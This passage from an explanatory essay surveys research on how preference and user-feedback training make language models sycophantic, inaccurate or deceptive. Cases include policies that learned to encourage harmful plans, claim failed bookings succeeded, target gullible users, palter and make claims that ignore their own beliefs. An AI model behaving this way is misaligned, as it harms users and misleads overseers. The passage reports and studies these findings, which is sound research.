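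Yet the model became more sycophantic. Blank and colleagues took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly and challenged each answer with 11 different replies, such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after.

They traced most of the increase to the models that had written the answers. In about half the comparisons, the chosen answer came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, on the assumption that the larger model's answer would be better. The larger model also gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. DPO teaches a policy to resemble the writer of the chosen answers more than the writer of the rejected ones, so the policy picked up this tendency along with the improvement in quality.

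Blank and colleagues trained 15 further models on answers from different pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the results. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels in the Qwen comparisons reduced the sycophancy rate to 0.6%. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious comparisons from the full dataset did not help, which suggests the cause was spread thinly across the data.

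This means that a developer can't rule out the problem by counting how often the agreeing response wins in a dataset. It does not disprove the theorems, which concern comparisons on the same prompts where sycophancy is measured. Only 11 of the 260,000 comparisons involved a user correcting a fact, and those corrections were usually reasonable. The size of the effect depends on the test. Yang and colleagues, who used longer and more forceful challenges, found a much smaller increase at the same stage of OLMo 3's training.

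Blank and colleagues recommend taking chosen and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic, for instance by having a judge pick answers from a large pool of models. Tülu 3's preference data came from such a pool, and the model's sycophancy fell slightly during DPO. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from the two Qwen models, DPO more than doubled the model's sycophancy.

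## Rewarding persuasion on purpose

In the earlier experiments, persuasiveness was a side effect of training or of an assertive tone. Other researchers have made persuasion the goal by rewarding a model for changing people's minds or being chosen by them. They check the model's claims separately, which lets them compare any gain in persuasion with the loss of accuracy.

### Changes of opinion as the reward

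In the largest of these experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed politics with one of 19 language models (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*). The topics were 707 policy positions, for example that the police should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public spaces. Each participant rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to win them over, and rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the participants' average final rating and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A month later, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

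The team used 56,283 conversations from the first of three studies to turn GPT-4o into a reward model. They trained it to predict, from the conversation up to each turn, how persuasive the whole conversation would be. It also learned to predict the participant's next message and their ratings of the conversation, which helped to prevent overfitting. Participants did not have to choose the better of two replies, and the training signal did not include whether claims were true.

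The second and third studies applied best-of-N at each turn of the conversation. In the second, the model under test drafted 12 replies to each message, and the participant received the one with the highest predicted effect. The third study used 20 drafts.

To measure accuracy, the researchers had GPT-4o extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Claims above 50 counted as accurate, and 81% met that standard. Two professional fact-checkers also rated 198 messages, and their scores correlated with the automated ones at 0.84. All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o in the first study, so this check can't show whether the automated ratings were as reliable for replies chosen by the reward model.

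### Separating the reward model from everything else

The reward model helped two sizes of Llama 3.1 most, raising their average persuasive effect by 2.32 points from a base of 7.3. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points. The smaller Llama, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models that their developers had already trained extensively gained only 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts varied less, leaving the reward model little to choose between.

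The table sets the reward model beside the other changes they tested.

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses the reply (Llama 3.1) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (Llama 3.1) | +0.26, may be chance | +4.89 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | +2.29 (all models) | −16 (March 2025 GPT-4o) |
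| March 2025 GPT-4o in place of August 2024 GPT-4o | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Ten times the computing power in pretraining (open models, same later training) | +1.83 | higher |

Rewarding persuasion directly reduced accuracy less than two changes that did not use the persuasion reward. One was OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, whose training the company has not described in enough detail to explain the drop in accuracy. The other was a prompt that told the model to cite specific studies and focus on information the participant was unlikely to know. With this prompt, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other prompts, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. The prompt therefore raised the number of inaccurate claims per conversation from about two to roughly nine or ten.

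By contrast, when the researchers gave open models of different sizes the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more accurate and more persuasive, probably because they knew more and had to guess less. Fine-tuning Llama on persuasive conversations also made it more accurate, but did little for its persuasiveness. Its accuracy may have improved because it was mostly imitating larger models, since the team had left out conversations with the weakest ones.

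Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the persuasion to the amount of information in a conversation. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all conditions. But conversations with the reward model contained only 1.15 more claims, which at 0.30 points each would account for 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain. That rate may differ when the prompt stays the same, but the reward model probably also selected for something the study does not identify, such as better-chosen evidence or clearer wording.

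Accuracy fell most when the changes were combined. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt, training and personal information about the participant, the effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. These conversations contained 22.5 claims instead of 5.6, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate instead of 16%. A participant would therefore have read about seven inaccurate claims instead of one, and about 16 accurate claims instead of five.

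### Training on what simulated audiences choose

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) replaced the human participants with simulated ones. Two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Their instructions were to stay faithful to the source.

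Each model wrote two messages per source. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 characters, who chose the product they would buy, the candidate they would support or the post they would like. El and Zou fine-tuned each model on the message that most characters chose. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the characters' comments on both messages.

The policy learned to imitate its own winning messages, which is close to training best-of-2 selection into the policy. Unlike standard RLHF, this method used no reward model or KL penalty, and the policy did not try out new answers against a reward during training. The table shows results for the version with comments. The last column gives the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged, for misrepresentation in sales and for disinformation in the other two tasks.

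| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Flagged messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but from different versions of the training. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from about 23 flagged pitches in 1,024 to about 27, which could easily be chance. The clearest rise was in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 flagged posts to 49. Llama's posts also won more often after training, but fewer were flagged.

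The measure of disinformation was crude. GPT-4o flagged any figure that did not appear in the source, so it counted correct figures from the model's memory and missed false statements that contained no numbers. When El and Zou described the characters only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, disinformation in campaign speeches no longer rose on average, though the models gained at least as much on average in every task as they had with the first audience. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language in the speeches rose with both audiences.

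To test whether the gains carried over to people, they showed pairs of pitches for 49 products to 38 participants, who chose the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This is close to its win rate with the simulated customers. The statistical test treated all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them, so the result is less certain than the reported p-value suggests.

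*Moloch's Bargain* used only one light round of training. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes a stronger test, which used reinforcement learning with the listener's change of belief as the only reward. Against a listener set up to be stubborn, the belief shift achieved by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 0.49 to 0.86. In one set of tests, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Training against a stubborn listener also produced more false information than training against a neutral one.

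### Why accuracy fell when nobody asked for falsehood

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether false claims are more persuasive than true ones by telling the largest Llama to invent evidence whenever that would work better than the truth. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points compared with the ordinary prompt for facts and evidence, but persuasion did not increase. Across their other conditions, inaccurate claims added nothing to persuasion once the total number of claims was taken into account. Both results suggest that falsehood was a by-product of persuasion rather than a cause of it. The first is weak evidence, though, because the instruction changed accuracy too little to test how persuasive widespread fabrication would be.

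A plausible explanation is that quantity and detail persuade, but a model eventually runs out of details it can recall. It can fill a list of five facts about rail funding with ones it recalls reliably, but for a list of 25 it has to add studies and figures that it recalls poorly or not at all. Detail had a similar effect in one of El and Zou's examples, a case for a sports watch. The untrained model did not mention the material. After one version of the training, the pitch praised its "high-quality materials", and after the other it described soft, flexible silicone, which was not in the product description.

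The simulated customers could not have caught this, because they saw only the two pitches. Participants in the political study could have looked claims up, but they had no source in front of them and received a fixed fee no matter how carefully they checked.

A rough calculation shows why checking matters. It uses the 0.30 points associated with each additional claim and assumes that catching a false claim moves a listener back by 2 points. If nobody checks, every extra claim gains 0.30 points, whether or not it is true. If listeners catch half of the false claims and 40% of the extra claims are false, one extra claim in five is caught. The average extra claim then loses 0.16 points (0.8 × 0.30 − 0.2 × 2), so a reward for persuasion discourages adding such claims. If only 10% of the extra claims are false, the average one still gains about 0.19 points. When listeners check, a model given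 the same reward therefore scores higher by keeping to claims it has fairly high confidence in.

People's own knowledge can help protect them from being persuaded of falsehoods. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which models argued for either true or false answers. Both kinds of argument were equally persuasive when people were unsure of the answer, but arguments for a falsehood were less successful when people were already confident of the truth. This protection is limited, because people gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. People also tend to consult AI systems about things they are unsure of.

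### Debates in which stronger persuaders helped

Persuasion and accuracy can also rise together. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions from QuALITY, the reading dataset in the dispute over the missing passage. Judges chose between two answers without seeing the story. In debate, two copies of a model that had the story each defended one answer over three rounds. In consultancy, a single model defended one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the model. In both setups, a tool marked quotations that matched the story word for word.

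Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. For model judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%. The researchers then made the arguments more persuasive, mainly with best-of-N, using a model that couldn't see the story to rate how convincing they were. Model judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. The team did not test human judges at different levels of persuasiveness.

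Khan and colleagues rated debaters on the Elo scale used in chess, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with different units:

P(correct side wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the rating of the debater with the correct answer minus that of its opponent. A lead of 100 points gives the correct side a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 200 gives it 76%. If extra skill helped both sides equally, d would stay the same and so would the judge's accuracy. In the experiment, d grew because more persuasive models benefited more from defending the correct answer.

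A consultant has no opponent to offset its skill. Suppose it argues for the right answer half the time, and convinces the judge in 85% of those cases and in 45% of the others. The judge is then correct 70% of the time. If better arguments raise the two rates to 90% and 65%, the judge's accuracy falls to 62.5%. Khan and colleagues suggest that their models already argued well for correct answers, so they had more room to improve when arguing for wrong ones.

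Without the quotation tool, judges became less accurate in both debate and consultancy, and Khan and colleagues warn that a debater with the wrong answer could then invent a different story. But persuasive consultants misled judges even with the tool. A real quotation can mislead if the passage that contradicts it is missing. When human judges chose wrongly after a consultancy, the most common reason was that they had failed to get the key quotations from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer.

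In these experiments, optimising for persuasion helped judges find the truth when they could verify the evidence and an opponent with the same evidence had a reason to supply what the other side left out. Participants in the political study had neither a way to verify the evidence nor such an opponent. El and Zou's customers saw two competing pitches, but neither pitch answered the other. Likewise, the second answer in an ordinary RLHF comparison usually does nothing to expose mistakes in the first.

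Khan and colleagues selected arguments without training the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports on debaters trained with DPO, again using questions from QuALITY. Training raised a debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and judges became more accurate as debaters improved. Training also raised the share of judgements in consultants' favour from 36% to 50%. But the debaters' learned skills worked better than the consultants' on GPT-4o, a judge not used in training.

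Debate does not help every judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6% after reading debates, and GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that difference could be due to chance.

Debate helps RLHF only if it produces better rewards. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests this by having a weaker judge score a stronger model's answer after reading a critic's argument about it. The paper compares the resulting labels with those from consultancy and from judging the answer alone. It also cites earlier experiments in which debate worked best of four methods for supervising a stronger system, although all four worked less well as that system grew stronger.

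## When the user is the evaluator: GPT-4o and the timing of feedback

A company with a popular chatbot can collect judgements more cheaply from its users than from paid labellers or debating models. It can put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every answer and train on the clicks. OpenAI did this for a GPT-4o update released in ChatGPT in April 2025, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please.

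### The April 2025 update

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

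OpenAI first explained the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, where it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback while trying to improve the model's default personality. On 2 May it published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). According to this account, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, as well as flattering users.

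OpenAI trains its chat models with several rewards at once, for correctness, helpfulness, safety, adherence to the company's written principles and whether users like the answers. The GPT-4o update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory of earlier chats and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

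This does not show that the thumbs feedback caused the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". Neither account describes the primary reward, gives the weights of the rewards, or compares versions trained with and without the thumbs feedback.

An invented example shows how changes that each seem harmless can cause problems when combined. Suppose an answer that agrees with a mistaken user scores 0.8 less than a correction, and each of three changes raises the agreeing answer's score by 0.3. Suppose also that the starting model agrees 30% of the time and that the optimisation pressure in the idealised formula is 4.

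| Changes included | Agreement's score lead | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.8 | 2% |
| One | −0.5 | 5% |
| Two | −0.2 | 16% |
| All three | +0.1 | 39% |

OpenAI tests such adjustments separately before it combines them. In the example, it would see a rise from 2% to 5% at most in those tests, and only if it was measuring sycophancy.

The combined model also went through tests before its release, but none of them tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Results from OpenAI's other automated tests generally looked good, as did those from an A/B test in which a small group of users tried the new model. OpenAI judges A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The test therefore partly measured what the new reward had trained the model to increase, so more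 thumbs-up were likely whether or not the answers had improved.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

### What a thumb records

A labeller usually follows written guidelines to compare two answers to a stranger's message. A user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down is rating an answer to their own message, so if the answer corrects a mistaken belief, the belief is usually theirs. They see one answer and may not realise that a better one was possible. They have no instructions on whether accuracy matters more than encouragement, and they usually click before they have acted on the advice.

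Suppose a user is furious that a colleague took credit for their work and wants to email the whole department about it. Answer A contains the email and praise for the user's courage. Answer B contains a suggestion to wait a day and a calmer message to the colleague. Of 100 labellers, 70 prefer B.

The developer then shows each answer to 1,000 users in the same position. A gets 60 thumbs up and 10 down, while B gets 30 up and 20 down. One simple score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of ups to downs, which is 1.79 for A and 0.41 for B.

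| Source of judgements | A's score lead | A's share after training, from 50%, with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 labellers comparing A and B | −0.85 | 30% |
| Users' thumbs | +1.39 | 80% |

More than nine in ten of these users did not click, so the score reflects only those who felt strongly enough to respond. Those users clicked before Monday, so the score also misses any regret they felt then about sending the email.

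Comparisons also control for the rater's mood and generosity. When one person judges two answers to the same message, these affect both judgments, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the answers' scores. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer has no such control, so a model can earn more thumbs-up without giving better answers, by putting people in a better mood or steering them away from tasks that are likely to end in disappointment.

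Users also know things that labellers don't, such as whether the suggested code ran on their computer. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because a user may give one to an answer that is convincing but wrong.

### Simulated users who reward harm

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined how badly training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback could go wrong. The experiments used language models to simulate users and started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained for safety.

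In each round, the current policy talked to simulated users, the simulation marked especially good and bad conversations, and the researchers trained the policy on those marks. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad rather than from pairs. The simulated users wanted things that conflicted with good advice.

| Situation | What users rewarded | What the policy learned |
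|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the plan | To encourage it |
| A booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | No mention of a failure | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Advice followed by a pleasant experience | To leave out the risks |
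| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The starting model had behaved well, apart from some sycophancy about politics and some bad advice in the third situation. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Larger Google Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned to behave harmfully.

Not all real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment but made only a minority of users susceptible. These users' backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent and gave more sensible feedback. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the policy learned to encourage their harmful plans and give everyone else ordinary advice. It did so even when the backgrounds did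 not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

Even such a small group can matter if the policy can tell who belongs to it. Suppose encouragement scores 2 points more than good advice with susceptible users and 2 points less with everyone else. If the policy could not tell the groups apart, encouragement would score an average of 1.92 points less than good advice, and training would make it rarer. If the conversation reveals who is susceptible, the idealised formula applies to each group separately, and the best policy encourages the susceptible users however few they are. Their number affects only how many examples the policy can learn from.

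Paid labellers are harder to exploit in this way. Williams and colleagues note that a model normally has no information about the labeller who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on labellers in general. Labellers who write the messages themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, are an exception.

The researchers also ran standard sycophancy and toxicity tests, which a developer might use to detect the problem. Scores often did not change, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. Such tests could have caught a broad change like the one in GPT-4o, but they may miss behaviour that appears only with certain users.

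Two remedies had mixed results. Adding conventional safety data, including hh-rlhf, improved the benchmark scores but reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when that data made up 75% of the training examples. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the policy stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to discourage people from travelling, which the filter was less likely to flag as harmful.

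No real people took part, and the researchers designed the users to reward harm. They acknowledge that the third situation in the table is unrealistic. The experiments show what training does with such feedback, but not how often real users give it. Williams and colleagues answer that a small minority of such users would be enough. They also cite the human study by Wen and colleagues as support, but its reading results are weaker evidence than they assumed because of the dispute over the missing passages.

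### How people rate advice that takes their side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, measured how people judge advice about personal conflicts. It first tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models took their side 51% of the time on average.

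The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. The table gives the estimated effect of the approving version on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict |
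|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likely to return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People therefore gave higher ratings to advice that made them less willing to apologise, and they trusted the approving model more. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People rated the supposed AI lower, but its approval influenced them just as much.

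The effect on quality is modest, about half a point to one point, but even a small difference is enough for a reward model to favour one kind of answer if it is consistent. Cheng and colleagues warn that training on immediate satisfaction could therefore make models more sycophantic, and probably already has. They did not train a model to test this.

The team compared approval only with disapproval, so some of the difference may come from people's dislike of criticism rather than their liking for flattery. They tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval. All the participants lived in the United States, and people in other cultures may judge such advice differently.

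Another experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), did include a neutral option. Its 500 participants talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging AI more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

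The preference for sycophancy does not seem to be universal. In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people received AI advice on 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences, and they did not prefer greater sycophancy. Although the model was measurably sycophantic, its advice on average moved people away from their initial leanings. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this effect.

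The results may differ because people want different things from different conversations. Someone describing a quarrel may want sympathy, while someone making a strategic decision may want information. A thumbs-up can mean that the user felt understood or that the response helped them decide, and the button does not record which. A reward model trained on these ratings pools the two, much as the training of Anthropic's first assistant pooled judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness.

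### Judging after the consequences

Some of the problems with thumbs come from their timing. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which evaluators learn what happened after a conversation before they judge it. They distinguish two estimates of how much an answer helped:

- foresight value = the average benefit over the outcomes that the user expects
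- hindsight value = the average benefit over the outcomes that a separate simulation produces

The answer can raise the foresight value by leading the user to a better decision or by making the user too optimistic. The simulation used for the hindsight value never receives the conversation, so the answer can change that value only by changing what the user does.

In one example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution but can see only the prices of three televisions. The chatbot has the full specifications, and none of the three has 8K. If the chatbot says so, the customer buys nothing, but if it falsely says that two of them have 8K, the customer buys one.

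Liang and colleagues define the customer's true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If suitable televisions cost $1,500 and $2,000, buying the $2,000 one gives a utility of 0.75. In the 8K example, the truthful answer gives a utility of 0 and the false one gives −1.

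Suppose 100 customers compare the two conversations as soon as they end, and 80 prefer the one with the false answer because it found them a television. After the television arrives, only 10 still prefer it. Suppose also that the policy gave the false answer 20% of the time before training, and that λ is 1.

| Time of judgement | False answer's score lead | False answers after training |
|---|---|---|
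| End of the conversation | +1.39 | 50% |
| After delivery | −2.20 | 3% |

For training, the researchers used Llama 3.1 70B in place of customers. It made a decision after each conversation, simulated the result, and compared pairs of conversations either before or after that simulation. The team collected 11,000 comparisons for each of three tasks: shopping, choosing restaurants and choosing courses. In the shopping simulations with Llama 2, training on hindsight judgements raised both satisfaction and true utility, whereas training on immediate judgements raised satisfaction while true utility fell below zero.

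Two hundred people then shopped with the help of one of two versions of Llama 3 8B. Each person received a requirement, asked the model about the products and decided whether to buy. They rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on hindsight judgements |
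|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for a developer who relies on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People liked the two chatbots about equally at the end of the chat, although one had left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. An A/B test that used only immediate ratings would not have favoured the better model.

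With hindsight, however, the evaluator judged later and also knew whether the television had 8K. A labeller with the specifications could have rejected the false answer immediately. The human study does not separate the effect of the delay from that of the extra information, so part of the benefit probably comes from the information and would also appear if evaluators checked the facts. Delay itself matters when nobody can know the answer in advance, for example whether a new television will still work in three years.

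### Claims that stopped following the facts

In *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), most of the same team later examined how immediate feedback had affected these chatbots' claims. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for its truth. For the cheapest product in each of 1,200 shopping scenarios, the researchers varied what the chatbot was told about the feature the customer wanted. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had that feature.

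| Chatbot's information | Before training | After training on immediate judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Training made a positive claim more likely in every row, including the one where the claim was true, so a developer who tested only products that had the feature would have recorded an improvement. Liang and colleagues emphasise that deception rose more when the feature was not specified than when it was absent. The odds of a false claim grew about 21-fold in the first case and 16-fold in the second, which is a fairly small difference.

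The researchers then tested whether the model had lost track of the facts or had only stopped reporting them. They asked it a separate multiple-choice question about the product and used the probability it gave to each option as a measure of its belief. Their Bullshit Index is

1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

The index is near 0 if the model's claims closely follow its beliefs, and near 1 if the two are unrelated. A model that consistently said the opposite of what it believed would also score near 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs. Training raised the index by 0.285. The model's beliefs changed much less than its claims, so Liang and colleagues conclude that it had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. That conclusion is plausible for a shopping task, where the relevant fact is usually in the model's input, but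 a multiple-choice probability is only an indirect measure of belief.

Some answers misled users with true statements, which is called paltering. For example, an investment adviser palters by mentioning a fund's strong past returns but not its high risk. Paltering became 57.8 percentage points more common in the shopping task. The estimated loss of utility from it also grew, from 0.49 to 0.89, making it more harmful than unsupported claims. A reward that checks each statement for accuracy would miss paltering, but a judgement after the purchase could penalise it.

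These effects show what RLHF can produce when models learn from the immediate judgements of a simulated shop customer who cannot check their answers, although the abstract attributes them to RLHF in general. On a wider set of assistant roles, the same kinds of misleading language increased by about 8 to 10 points, so the effect carried over to other tasks in a weaker form.

### Whether simulated hindsight can replace real outcomes

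Liang and colleagues argue that a simulation can be useful even when it is inaccurate, because the chatbot cannot use persuasion to get a more favourable prediction. But a policy can still learn to exploit the simulation's mistakes by changing what users do. If the simulation wrongly predicts that a cheap brand of television lasts ten years, training will favour recommending that brand, even though the chatbot did not cause the error.

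The shopping task is also unusually easy to simulate, because the product's specifications determine the outcome. In the conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied, the simulation would have to predict how a friend would react to an apology, based only on the user's side of the story. If it gave that account too much weight, it could repeat the same bias. Liang and colleagues expect more complicated situations to need simulations that adapt to the context and the user.

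Feedback can also come too early when users give it after acting on the advice. Williams and colleagues simulated users who were deciding whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a pleasant experience and then gave better feedback. They gave it before the harm appeared, and the policy learned to play down the risks.

After the rollback, OpenAI planned to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This would help if users came to regret following bad advice. It would help less if they never found out that the advice was bad, or if OpenAI measured satisfaction by whether people came back, since people in the *Science* study were more willing to return to the model that took their side. Real outcomes, such as a returned product or a repaired friendship, are better evidence, but they are slow to appear, often private, and also affected by other events. Developers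 could use a few of them to check whether simulated judgements are broadly accurate.

### Training against sycophancy since the rollback

OpenAI trained its next major model, GPT-5, with a reward aimed directly at sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model that August, explains that OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy on conversations resembling real use and used those scores as the reward. OpenAI had changed GPT-4o's system prompt in April, but the report notes that such changes have less effect than further training.

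| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most recent version | Fixed set of messages | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast version | Fixed set of messages | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | Fixed set of messages | 0.040 |
| GPT-5, fast version | Early tests with real users, compared with GPT-4o | 69% less sycophancy for free users, 75% less for paying users |

Lower scores are better. The comparison is with the latest GPT-4o, not the version OpenAI withdrew, so the improvement is not just the removal of the April update. The result from real users is more convincing because it comes from a random sample of answers to messages that nobody had selected for the test. But if OpenAI measured sycophancy in a similar way to how it scored it for the reward, the figures partly show that the model had learned to satisfy its grader. The section on sycophancy also doesn't report how often GPT-5 contradicts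 users who are right, which would show whether the new reward had the side effect that other researchers found.

The same card describes training that more directly addresses failures like the failed booking in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. OpenAI deliberately broke tools during training and rewarded the reasoning version of GPT-5 for admitting that it could not finish the task. In a test with broken browsing tools, the model answered deceptively 11% of the time, compared with 61% for the earlier model o3. The developers knew which tools were broken, so the reward did not depend on what a user could see.

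OpenAI then focused more on people who come to depend on ChatGPT emotionally. In October 2025 it updated GPT-5 with advice from more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test of emotional reliance. Emotional reliance overlaps with sycophancy, but a model can encourage dependence without endorsing false beliefs, and vice versa.

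By August 2026, the test used simulated users who reacted to the model over long conversations, which can expose behaviour that a single message would not. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's card for that month's ChatGPT models, reports that 96.1% of replies from GPT-5.6 Sol met its standard on emotional reliance, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced. OpenAI treats the two as comparable and saw no increase in undesirable responses in tests with real users. The simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, so the percentages do not describe ordinary use.

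That card has no separate section on sycophancy. It covers an update to models that already had a fuller card, so the omission does not mean that OpenAI stopped measuring sycophancy. However, readers cannot tell from the card whether the gains reported for GPT-5 have lasted. Across the industry, Schwardmann found that leading models were not becoming more sycophantic over time.

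## Rewards defined by written instructions: goblins, rubrics and principles

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins. Much of the habit came from a reward for "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. The habit did far less harm than the flattery of a year earlier, but it had a similar cause, a reward that favoured something its designers had not intended.

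### A reward that favoured goblins

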